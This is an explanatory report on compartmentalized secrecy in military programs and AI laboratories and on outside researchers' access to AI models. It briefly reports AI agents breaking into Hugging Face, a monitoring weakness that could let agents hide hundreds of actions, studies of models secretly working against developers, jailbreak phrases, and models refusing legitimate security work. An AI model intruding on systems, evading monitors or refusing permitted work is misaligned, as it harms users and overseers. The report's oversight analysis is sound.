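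Budget figures suggest that much of military space spending is still hidden. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Space Force requested $21.6 billion for space control, which covers protecting American satellites and countering an enemy's. Defense Daily's *Space Control Budget More Than Doubles* reported an industry group's finding that about $19.4 billion of this, or 90%, was classified or too vaguely described to examine. That total includes ordinary classified work, so it doesn't show how much is special access. It would also stay the same if officials moved all the special access programs down to Top Secret, so it is a poor test of the policy. A better test would be the number of space programs that have left special access since 2024, or the number of people and allied governments admitted to those that remain.

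The Pentagon has made some visible progress in bringing in companies. In 2026 the Space Force's commercial office started Access to the Classified Ecosystem for Space, a program that helps companies get approvals for classified work. It extends an earlier effort that supported 19 companies. ExecutiveGov's *SSC’s COMSO Seeks Faster Classified Industry Access via ACES* reports that Colonel Tim Trimailo, the office's director, said the government could not fully discuss threats and needs with industry without such access.

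The new program does not change the special access rules, and a company cannot apply on its own. It must first find a government sponsor that has already identified a need for classified work with it. The program should help companies whose usefulness is already obvious to someone in the government. But a company with relevant experience that the officials in charge don't know about, like Lockheed when the stealth study began, would still have to learn of the opportunity some other way.

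## Compartments inside AI laboratories

AI companies decide for themselves who can see what, and they disclose much less about this than the Pentagon, which publishes its rules for admitting people to secret programs. Most of what outsiders know comes from former employees, unnamed sources in news reports, and the published policies of two small organizations. These accounts describe how compartments work and how people feel about them, but none measures how much time staff lost to compartments or how many mistakes went unnoticed because of them.

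### Four kinds of secret

An AI laboratory may want to hide its model weights, training methods, unreleased plans and any dangerous findings. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training methods range from a model's architecture, or basic design, to small tricks that make training cheaper. A dangerous finding might be a way to get a model to help build a weapon.

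| Secret | How it could get out | Who needs it for research |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies very large files | Few people need a copy, since most can use the model without one |
| Training methods | Conversation, notes, code, or an employee changing jobs | Anyone trying to improve them |
| Unreleased plans | Gossip and leaked messages | People whose projects depend on each other |
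| Dangerous findings | Papers, talks and examples | People building defenses, including at rival companies |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the security of weights and the security of methods as separate problems. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded computers and still let all its researchers talk to each other. But a researcher can carry a method out of the building in their head, so protecting methods means restricting who learns them, which may exclude people who could have improved them.

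### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began by studying the theory of how to make very capable AI safe. In November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

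In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) gave several reasons for delaying the sharing of results. One was that ideas about safety might also help people build powerful AI sooner, and it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will. He pointed out that probability theory cannot recognize a picture of a cat, but it helped researchers develop software that can. Quist's example of Galvani's frogs also shows that uses are hard to predict, though Quist took this as a reason to share results.

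Another reason was that researchers at MIRI had been avoiding some lines of thought because they would have had to work out whether the results were safe to publish. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that ideas would not be shared outside. Researchers, including Soares, reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and was of little use to the outsiders.

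He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money and get useful criticism from outside, and it would lose some chances to help other people's work. But he predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research overall.

The reports of freer thinking count as evidence, but they come from people who favored the policy, and Soares did not compare how much the researchers produced with and without it. The early news on recruitment was good. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three additional research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and projected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But MIRI was also recruiting harder and had more money than before, so these figures do not show that secrecy was harmless.

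In principle, the policy restricted outsiders more than colleagues. Soares wanted researchers to share ideas inside MIRI first and worry about publication later, much like the bargain at Los Alamos. But Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017, before the announcement, wrote in 2021 that she had learned almost nothing about her colleagues' secret projects. She said researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. If her account is typical, MIRI had already lost some of the internal discussion that was supposed to make up for its isolation.

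At the end of 2020, MIRI reported slow progress on its new research directions and said it was considering a change of strategy. In mid-2023 it began to turn toward policy and public communication, as Barnett and Scher describe. Keeping the research private evidently did not speed it up enough to succeed, but the secrecy may not have caused the failure. The problems were very hard, and researchers who publish also get stuck on them. Because most of the work stayed private, outsiders cannot tell whether a critic would have spotted a dead end sooner.

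### Conjecture's three levels

In July 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published a more formal system, its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. The policy covered information that could help people build powerful AI sooner, such as code or a technique for training models faster. Conjecture expected to find such information by accident during its safety research.

The policy had three levels. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, only specified groups could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one. Each secret project had a list of the people who knew about it. The list also included any details they could discuss more widely, which is a simple form of sanitization. To add someone, a member first asked the project leader, and then everyone on the list could object. Staff could say they worked on secret projects but nothing more, and ideally nobody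 without need-to-know would learn how many such projects existed.

Conjecture justified these limits with arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. The company concluded that secrets shared with all its staff would leak, which is too strong, since at 99% they would more likely than not stay secret. The percentages are illustrative and not based on a count of leaks. But the formula does show why telling fewer people helps. With five people at 95% each, the chance that all of them keep every secret is about 77%.

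The policy also noted that asking many people about a problem helps a lot, and that a company needs shared information to avoid running the same project twice. Its main answer was an "infohazard coordinator", the chief executive Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret and private project. He was in effect a cross-compartment reviewer who could notice two teams duplicating each other's work. But he could hardly have been an expert on every project, and a hacker who got into his files might have found all of them.

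Other rules made secrecy easier to impose than to lift. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. He and every member had to agree to move it from secret to private. Publishing it then required every member to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Similarly, at the wartime Patent Office, one agency could get an invention sealed, but all four had to agree to release it.

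Conjecture also preferred to hide whole projects instead of single ideas, because people can keep track of a few large secrets more easily than many small ones. It accepted that this would hide some harmless information. Staff were supposed to share secrets aloud and avoid writing them down, which reduces the risk of theft but gives colleagues fewer records to check. As the Fogbank episode showed, a team that keeps few records may later struggle to repeat its own work.

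Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* was still on its website in December 2024. The company had planned to discuss it with all staff every quarter. The results of those discussions would have been the best evidence of whether the policy stopped leaks or slowed research, but Conjecture does not appear to have published them.

### Tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had been tightening its security since the previous summer. One measure, reportedly called *tenting* at OpenAI, restricted a project and discussion of it to approved staff. The best-known example is o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 to work through problems step by step before answering. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. SiliconANGLE's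 *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) also describes restrictions on access to code and data.

One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI had apparently drawn one boundary around the whole project. Under such a system, an engineer who needs to know only how much computing power a new model will use must either be given access to the whole project or plan without the figure. The same person said that, over time, OpenAI gave more people access to only the parts they needed.

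That change resembles the subcompartments of the satellite programs. It should help people do their jobs while limiting what each can reveal, but it requires more decisions about who needs which part. The people making those decisions have to understand the work, or they may withhold a fact without realizing it is important, as Army officers did at Oak Ridge.

SiliconANGLE reported that tenting had slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* also described frustrated teams and slower collaboration. Both retold the same Financial Times report, so they do not confirm each other. Neither identified a project that ran late or an error that an excluded colleague could have caught. The complaint is good evidence that the first version of tenting was awkward to use, but it does not show how much time was lost.

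The benefits are just as hard to measure. OpenAI reportedly sped up its security changes after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025, though it told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any particular breach. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Tenting does little to stop distillation, because a rival can collect the answers by using the finished product. Tenting is better at limiting what a disloyal employee or a hacker can learn about work in progress.

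OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* links this policy to protecting model weights. It can make software harder to use, but it does not stop researchers from discussing ideas.

### Practice in late 2026

More than a year later, much of OpenAI was still fairly open to its own staff. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a shared repository that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their jobs. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one did not contain model weights or critical details of its models. These accounts could both be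 true if OpenAI guarded a few projects closely and left most other work open to staff.

The shared repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. The firm reported its findings to OpenAI, which said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

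A company's own AI tools can also weaken its compartments. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charges are unproven. An assistant that can search every company document lets employees bypass the company's compartments unless it applies each user's access limits.

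Former employees told Reuters that OpenAI's leaders had cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI said it invested heavily in protecting itself. One source said that in August the executive leading its new security effort had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. This is one of the few available figures for how much labor tighter security diverts from other work, but it covers much more than compartments and does not show how far that other work fell behind.

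Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2023 interview that his company limits how many people know its key methods for training models more efficiently. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excluded model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. Anthropic evidently guards architecture more closely than most of its safety work, but the limits on METR's access do not show how many of Anthropic's own staff know the details.

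Anthropic's secrets can also leak through ordinary office conversation. In late October a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached internal chat channels on Slack where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic acknowledged that the data included business contacts and basic account records. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2023, when a hacker took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company. Employees had discussed sensitive work in those channels, so the hacker did not need access to a restricted project.

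Google DeepMind's known restrictions mostly concern publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Such a delay keeps results from competitors without necessarily hiding them from colleagues. Google also has reason to worry about its own staff. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology to benefit China. Compartments might have reduced what he could take, but they would not have protected anything he needed for his job.

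### The dispute over tighter secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made one of the best-known cases for guarding training methods. In 2023 he sent OpenAI's board a memo warning that foreign governments could steal the company's secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that the company denied any connection between the firing and the memo, and that another outlet said he was fired for allegedly leaking information to journalists.

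In an essay published that June, he argued that stealing the key methods could be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought too many people at the leading laboratories knew those methods, and that the companies did little to screen them or divide up the information. He pointed to trading firms, which manage to protect valuable ideas that an employee could explain in an hour.

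The thefts and break-ins of the past few years support his claim that AI companies are vulnerable. His estimate of what the methods are worth is a judgment. A thief would still need skilled engineers and a lot of computing power to use them, and a rival might soon discover the same methods independently. The comparison with trading firms is useful but incomplete, because a trading firm can usually tell from its profits whether an idea works, while an AI company may not learn as quickly that its safety methods have failed.

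Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, worries about that second kind of mistake. He argues that if a company develops very powerful AI in secret, too few people will be able to notice errors in its safety work. The staff who know about the project may be rushed, share the same assumptions, and depend on the company for their careers. His argument is also a judgment, since nobody has compared secret and open development of such systems. The surveillance program that relied on John Yoo's unreviewed opinions shows that the danger is realistic.

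Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, predicts that strict security would also hinder research. He uses RAND's five-level security scale, whose top two levels are meant for protection against governments. By his account, no company had reached the third level in 2024. In his view, full protection at the top levels could mean intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel, windowless rooms, and a ban on personal phones and ordinary chat software. He thinks such rules would severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research, so companies are unlikely to adopt them unless governments make their competitors do the same.

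Belfield gives no figures, and most of these measures are not compartments. A researcher might accept working in a windowless room but object to being unable to talk freely with colleagues inside it. Belfield also warns that secrecy reduces debate and lets false beliefs survive, and cites American fears during the Cold War of falling behind the Soviet Union in bombers and missiles. He recommends strong protection for whistleblowers, oversight by Congress and the courts, and a culture of internal debate like RAND's in the 1950s, though RAND is an awkward model because it told its cleared consultant very little in 1958.

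Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo are partly talking about different information. A company could keep secret the methods that make its training cheaper and still publish what its models can do, how it tested them and what went wrong. This compromise does not work when the same fact is both a commercial secret and evidence about safety, as a model's architecture can be.

The conflict became public at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Some current models write out their reasoning in a form people can check for signs of trouble. Three OpenAI safety researchers worried that new architectures might make models more capable but hide more of that reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher and fired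 them in September.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers denied sharing confidential information and said they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. The outside researcher denied leaking anything to reporters. Because the evidence is private, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

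OpenAI's rules did leave some room for discussion. One of the three had used a channel with about two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, to share an outside proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible. He said he later got permission to discuss a similar proposal of his own with the outside researcher, after removing company secrets. After the firings, another of the three said colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He was a party to the dispute, and those colleagues' views may not be representative of staff, but if his account is accurate, the firings may have discouraged safety warnings that broke no rule.

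Splitting up safety work can add to this problem even when nobody intends to keep secrets. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team and made senior staff in separate existing groups responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the leaders for each subject reported to its head of safety. The new arrangement puts reviewers closer to the engineers, which may help catch mistakes early. It could also leave nobody clearly responsible for a risk that spans two subjects, unless the head of safety can see all the relevant projects and has time to compare them.

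OpenAI may have the information to measure some of these costs. It used the strict form of tenting first and the looser one later, and its records might show how long people waited for access under each, how often two teams solved the same problem, and how many errors newly admitted colleagues found. The comparison would be rough because the projects would differ in other ways, but it would be better evidence than one employee's complaint.

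## Project-scoped access to AI models for outside researchers

Scientists outside the AI companies use advanced models to design drugs, look for security flaws and test whether the models are dangerous. Some of this work needs abilities or information that the companies withhold from ordinary customers. Under *project-scoped access*, a company provides these to a named research project with its own people, tools, purpose and end date. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were running several programs that nearly fit this description, though some had no published end date.

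### What a project can receive

| What the project receives | What could leak | Can the company log its use? | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Answers that a rival could use to train its own model | Yes | Yes, except answers already saved |
| A model with fewer safeguards | Dangerous answers, such as a working cyberattack | Yes | Yes, except answers already saved |
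| Fine-tuning (further training on the project's own examples) | A version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests | Yes, if the training runs on the company's computers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Internal activations | Clues to the model's architecture | Yes | Yes, except data already saved |
| Reasoning logs | Training methods, private data and dangerous details | Yes | Yes, except what readers copied or remember |
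| Model weights | The whole model | Not after someone copies them elsewhere | Not after someone copies them elsewhere |

*Internal activations* are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, look for patterns in these numbers, such as a signal that appears when the model gives an answer despite having evidence that the answer is false. Even a small sample reveals the model's width, because it shows the number of values at each step.

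*Reasoning logs* record the steps a model writes out before it answers, and can help an investigator tell a deliberate attempt to cheat from an ordinary mistake. METR and Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, documented an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed method for such investigations, which combines transcripts with staff interviews and a study of the training that might have encouraged the behavior.

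Unlike security clearances, these kinds of access aren't ranked from lower to higher, so a company can give each project what it needs. A drug designer may need a model that answers more biology questions and not need its activations, while an interpretability team may need the activations and be able to work with every safeguard in place. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it doesn't intend to, so a company that allows it should assume it may also be granting access to a less restricted model.

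### Using a model without learning how it was made

An engineer cleared for a stealth aircraft program learns how the aircraft avoids radar and keeps that knowledge after the job ends, even if a security officer collects all the documents. By contrast, a biologist can send questions to an AI model over a controlled connection without learning how the company trained it or holding a copy of its weights. The company can record every question and close the connection at any time.

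Approving the wrong laboratory is much less serious when the company can stop further use the day it finds the mistake. The Army could not take back what Klaus Fuchs knew about implosion. Anthropic's restricted Mythos models are its most capable ones for cybersecurity and biology. According to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time because of export controls, then restored it for a set of American organizations with the government's approval.

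Withdrawing access does not recover the answers people have already saved. Somebody who obtained a working attack on a power company's computers still has it after the account closes. Logging also puts researchers' unpublished ideas and their clients' security weaknesses in another company's records. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. It is developing a version that would run its automated checks on records stored in the customer's own systems, leaving the customer in control of the data.

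Remote access also requires someone to run the computers that host the model. This is less of a burden for OpenAI than for a university group that has built a biological AI tool and would find it easier to post the weights online. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their tools and control access to them.

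The comparison with a controlled connection doesn't hold for *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a company to check its safety practices. They read internal documents and talk to engineers, so they learn secrets much as someone read into a special access program does. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the devices never left the building. Keeping the devices on site protects files, but it doesn't stop researchers from remembering what they learned.

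### The terms in late 2026

OpenAI's biology program and Anthropic's cyber program are mainly for people who want to use a model. Other outside researchers want to inspect one, as METR did at Anthropic and Apollo Research, another AI safety organization, did at OpenAI.

| | OpenAI, biology research | Anthropic, cyber "Red Team" tier | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Organizations apply and describe their research and safeguards | Organizations apply, with up to 75 users each | Anthropic chose METR and admitted six of its staff | OpenAI chose Apollo, which is sending six people |
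| Purpose | Activities in the approved application | Authorized attacks on the organization's own systems | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| Duration | No end date in the terms | No end date in the terms | No end date reported | Four months |
| Contact with other teams | No link to other projects in the terms | Only the team named in the application may use the access | Anthropic's staff may share information with METR as with colleagues | Discussions with OpenAI's researchers |
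| Publication | No review in the program's terms | No review in the program's terms | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

Under OpenAI's biology contract, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organization may use the program only for the research in its approved application and must tell OpenAI if the details change. It must also name someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its discretion.

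OpenAI has a separate access process for GPT-Rosalind, its specialized biology model. At first only organizations in the United States could apply, but in September OpenAI opened applications to eligible organizations worldwide (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Applicants must show that their research has a public benefit, that they have controls against misuse, and that only approved users will have access.

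Anthropic opened its Mythos models to outsiders in stages. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations that secure important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this gave them time to fix weaknesses before attackers obtained similar models. That head start becomes less valuable as similar models spread. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and security teams can now apply through a general program.

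Some of the current rules resemble those of a Pentagon compartment. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work and has no default limit on users, while the two upper tiers, for people who carry out authorized attacks, allow 75 and 25 users. The organization's administrators count toward these limits, much as security staff now count toward the billets in a special access program. If an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. Adding one user by mistake can therefore stop the work of 75 people, which does not normally happen under a billet system.

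In OpenAI's cyber program, Daybreak, an organization approved for the upper tier, Daybreak Red, still needs separate approval to use the GPT-6 Cyber model. This access works only in the account or project that OpenAI names in its approval, and stays off until someone turns it on. The organization cannot share it with customers or other outsiders. Anthropic lets a security firm with further approval use Claude on a client's behalf, subject to a form of sanitization in which the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw answers.

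Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, test some models before release. For GPT-5 in 2025, the longest continuous access OpenAI gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Some testers could use versions without safety filters or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This access was fairly deep, but three weeks leaves little time to find an error in a test, correct it and rerun it.

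Researchers and security staff have documented some ways these restrictions hinder research and security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports complaints from many cyber defenders that leading models often refused their legitimate requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of a Mythos model, its head of product management for research told Axios that the safeguards were deliberately conservative and might divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic limited biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models while it worked with the US government on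 a program to let them use Mythos.

Anthropic's test results give one measure of the loss. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. They are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss is small when averaged over many fields, but it could be much larger for a virologist whose questions are mostly the kind the safeguards block.

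The inspectors' main dispute with the companies is over publication. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted substantial control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic eventually gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still remove details in narrow categories, such as its models' architecture, and METR can publicly dispute the removals without revealing the removed details. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

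At OpenAI, the pilot produced a 61-page private report and a broad public summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The terms improved in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

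That last condition protects OpenAI from rumors but weakens one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Employees are most useful to an evaluator when they know something the documents leave out, and OpenAI can decline to confirm those statements. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

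In three weeks, the pilot's two visitors found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

### Three teams and a faulty grading script

Separate projects can all make the same mistake. In a hypothetical case, a company gives three outside teams access to an unreleased model. One tests its knowledge of biology, another tests whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and the third studies its activations. The teams do not know about each other. Each gives the model 100 tasks and grades the answers with a script the company supplied.

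The script reads only the first 2,000 words of each answer, so it marks a correct answer wrong if the solution comes later.

| Team | Tasks the model solved | Solutions the script missed | Reported score | How the team explains the low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60 | 25 | 35% | The model lacks practical laboratory knowledge |
| Cyber | 55 | 35 | 20% | The remaining safeguards are getting in the way |
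| Interpretability | 70 | 30 | 40% | The model seems to know answers that it does not give |

Each explanation is reasonable to a specialist in that field. The interpretability team's mistake is the most alarming, because the team might report that the model is hiding its abilities. The other two teams worked separately, but their scores are not independent because they share the script. A manager who sees both scores may still take them as independent evidence that the model is fairly weak and safe to release.

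If the teams compared their failures, they would soon notice that long answers nearly always failed, whatever the subject. But they could catch this fault without meeting, and a little checking by hand would do more here than an elaborate system for sharing information. For example, the biology team has 65 answers marked wrong, 25 of which are actually right. A biologist who read five of the 65 at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one correct answer.

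After the biologist finds the fault, the biology team can repair its own copy of the script and publish a correct score, but because the teams are separated, the other two teams continue with the faulty version. A one-sentence warning would be enough, and it would not need to include any biology, attacks or activations. As with the danger of an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge, the people at risk could have the facts they need without learning anyone's secrets.

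The published terms of the cyber and biology programs mainly restrict who can use the models and for what, so a warning about a script would not obviously break them. But the terms describe no way for approved teams to find each other. The company knows about all three teams and could pass the warning on if the biologists think to report the fault and whoever receives the report realizes other teams have the same script.

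Reviewers of real AI companies already divide the work in a similar way. SecureBio is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and METR has reviewed the sections on automated research and on whether models might act against their instructions. The division makes sense because the subjects need different experts, but it also means somebody has to check whether the chapters rely on the same tests or assumptions.

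### Two reviewers who see everything

Reviewers with access to every compartment could do that checking. In the earlier illustration of 100 people in ten sealed groups, nine colleagues had about a 17% chance of catching an error. Suppose the laboratory hires two such reviewers, each with a 20% chance of spotting any given error. The chance that someone catches it rises to about 47% (1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.8²).

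The reviewers also add a risk. If each has the same 1% chance of leaking as everyone else, the results are:

| | Ten sealed groups | With two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone catches a given error | 17% | 47% |
| Chance that a given group's secrets leak | 10% | 11% |
| Chance that one person leaks all the groups' secrets | none | 2% |

If each of the ten groups makes one error, the reviewers catch about three errors that would otherwise have survived, but they also add 0.18 to the expected number of groups whose secrets leak. By this estimate, the reviewers are worthwhile unless a leak from one group does more than about 17 times (3 ÷ 0.18) as much harm as an uncaught error. That threshold is lower if losing everything at once is worse than ten separate leaks, as it would be if a thief needed all ten parts to copy the model.

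The 20% figure is probably too generous for people who have to follow ten groups. If the reviewers have time to look properly at only half the work, the combined chance of catching an error falls to about 32%. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says METR's six people at Anthropic would spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents. He has no inside knowledge of their work, but this estimate supports his concern.

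A laboratory can improve the trade-off between secrecy and outside review by limiting what reviewers see. To catch a faulty script, for example, a reviewer needs the script and a sample of answers, but not the model's weights or training details. Reviewers with this limited access would miss some errors, including any that depend on the model's architecture.

Companies reasonably object that reviewers who move among them could carry secrets to rivals, but four companies have tried a version of this arrangement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information about the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could approve which of its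 non-public evidence appeared, but none had editorial control.

This procedure lets a reviewer notice that two rivals have the same problem without showing either one the other's files. It worked well enough for METR to tentatively plan another round in late 2026. All four companies took part, which suggests that they can accept a shared reviewer under these terms. Their participation does not show that no secrets leaked, which would be hard to know so soon.

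How reviewers are chosen may matter more than how many there are. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, much as the White House chose which Justice Department lawyer would assess its surveillance program. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic is paying for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems a sensible minimum. Letting someone outside the company choose at least one of any two reviewers would be safer, though the company would need a chance to object to a person with ties to a competitor.

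### Rules that would connect the projects

The three teams in the example could have warned each other if they had been able to look up who else was using the model in a register of projects. The Pentagon of the 1980s had no complete list of its special access programs, but an AI company should find such a list much easier to compile, because it already has most of the information from approving each project and controlling the accounts.

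AI companies and their customers have good reasons to keep parts of such a register private. A drug company may not want its competitors to know what it is studying, and a list of the teams with the least restricted models would help a hacker decide whom to attack. But a useful entry could give only the model version, any shared tools, the dates and a way to contact the team. The AI company could leave out the project's purpose and even replace the team's name with a forwarding address. Projects that do not need this protection can be public, and METR's *Featured Research* already lists many of its studies with AI companies by date.

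A register helps only if people are allowed to use it to warn others. OpenAI's biology contract requires organizations to report misuse and security failures to OpenAI, but this requirement doesn't give them a right to inform other researchers. A better rule would let a team tell other registered projects about a hazard or a faulty tool without first asking permission.

The strongest objection is that a warning can be dangerous. If a team finds a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards, sending the phrase to 50 other teams would almost guarantee a leak. The team could instead tell the other teams that the safeguard is unreliable and send the phrase only to the company and a government institute. Most warnings can be split this way, because people can usually protect themselves with less information than they would need to cause harm.

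*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes something similar for companies: developers would report early signs of dangerous abilities to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests reveal them, even before a model's release. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as the abilities approached an agreed danger threshold, and could classify it if necessary. This would give the institutes a view across several companies. The Army officers at Oak Ridge also had a wide view, but they lacked the knowledge of physics to use it. An institute would need enough experts to recognize which projects a report affects, and it would have to send out warnings as readily as it received reports.

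Researchers also need to know that they will not be fired for giving a warning. After OpenAI dismissed three employees in the dispute over its model designs, two of them told CNBC that they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI rejected this account. A written rule on which hazards staff may report, to whom and in how much detail would have given both sides a clearer standard, though it would not have settled what the three disclosed.

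Good research often goes beyond what the original application covered. A security team may start with a hospital's computers and discover that the weakness is in a DNA synthesizer. Anthropic's cyber program relaxes only cyber safeguards, so the team would need separate permission for the biology work. An engineer working between two programs had the same problem under the Pentagon's older need-to-know test.

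Fast changes of scope would reduce this problem. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest cyber tier in two days and those for its Red Team tier in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for the highest tier, which it reviews with the US government. A two-week wait is tolerable at the start of a year-long project but would use up most of a three-week test. An organization can already add people from its approved team without reapplying, and it can use a lower tier, if it qualifies, while it waits for a higher one.

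A company could extend this approach by approving changes to a project's research question within a day or two if the people, the model and the depth of access stay the same. Deeper access, such as a move from queries to fine-tuning, would still need a full review. An attacker could start with a harmless project and widen it in small steps, so reviewers should compare each new scope with the original application as well as with the previous version. This takes more time, but much less than reviewing a new applicant.

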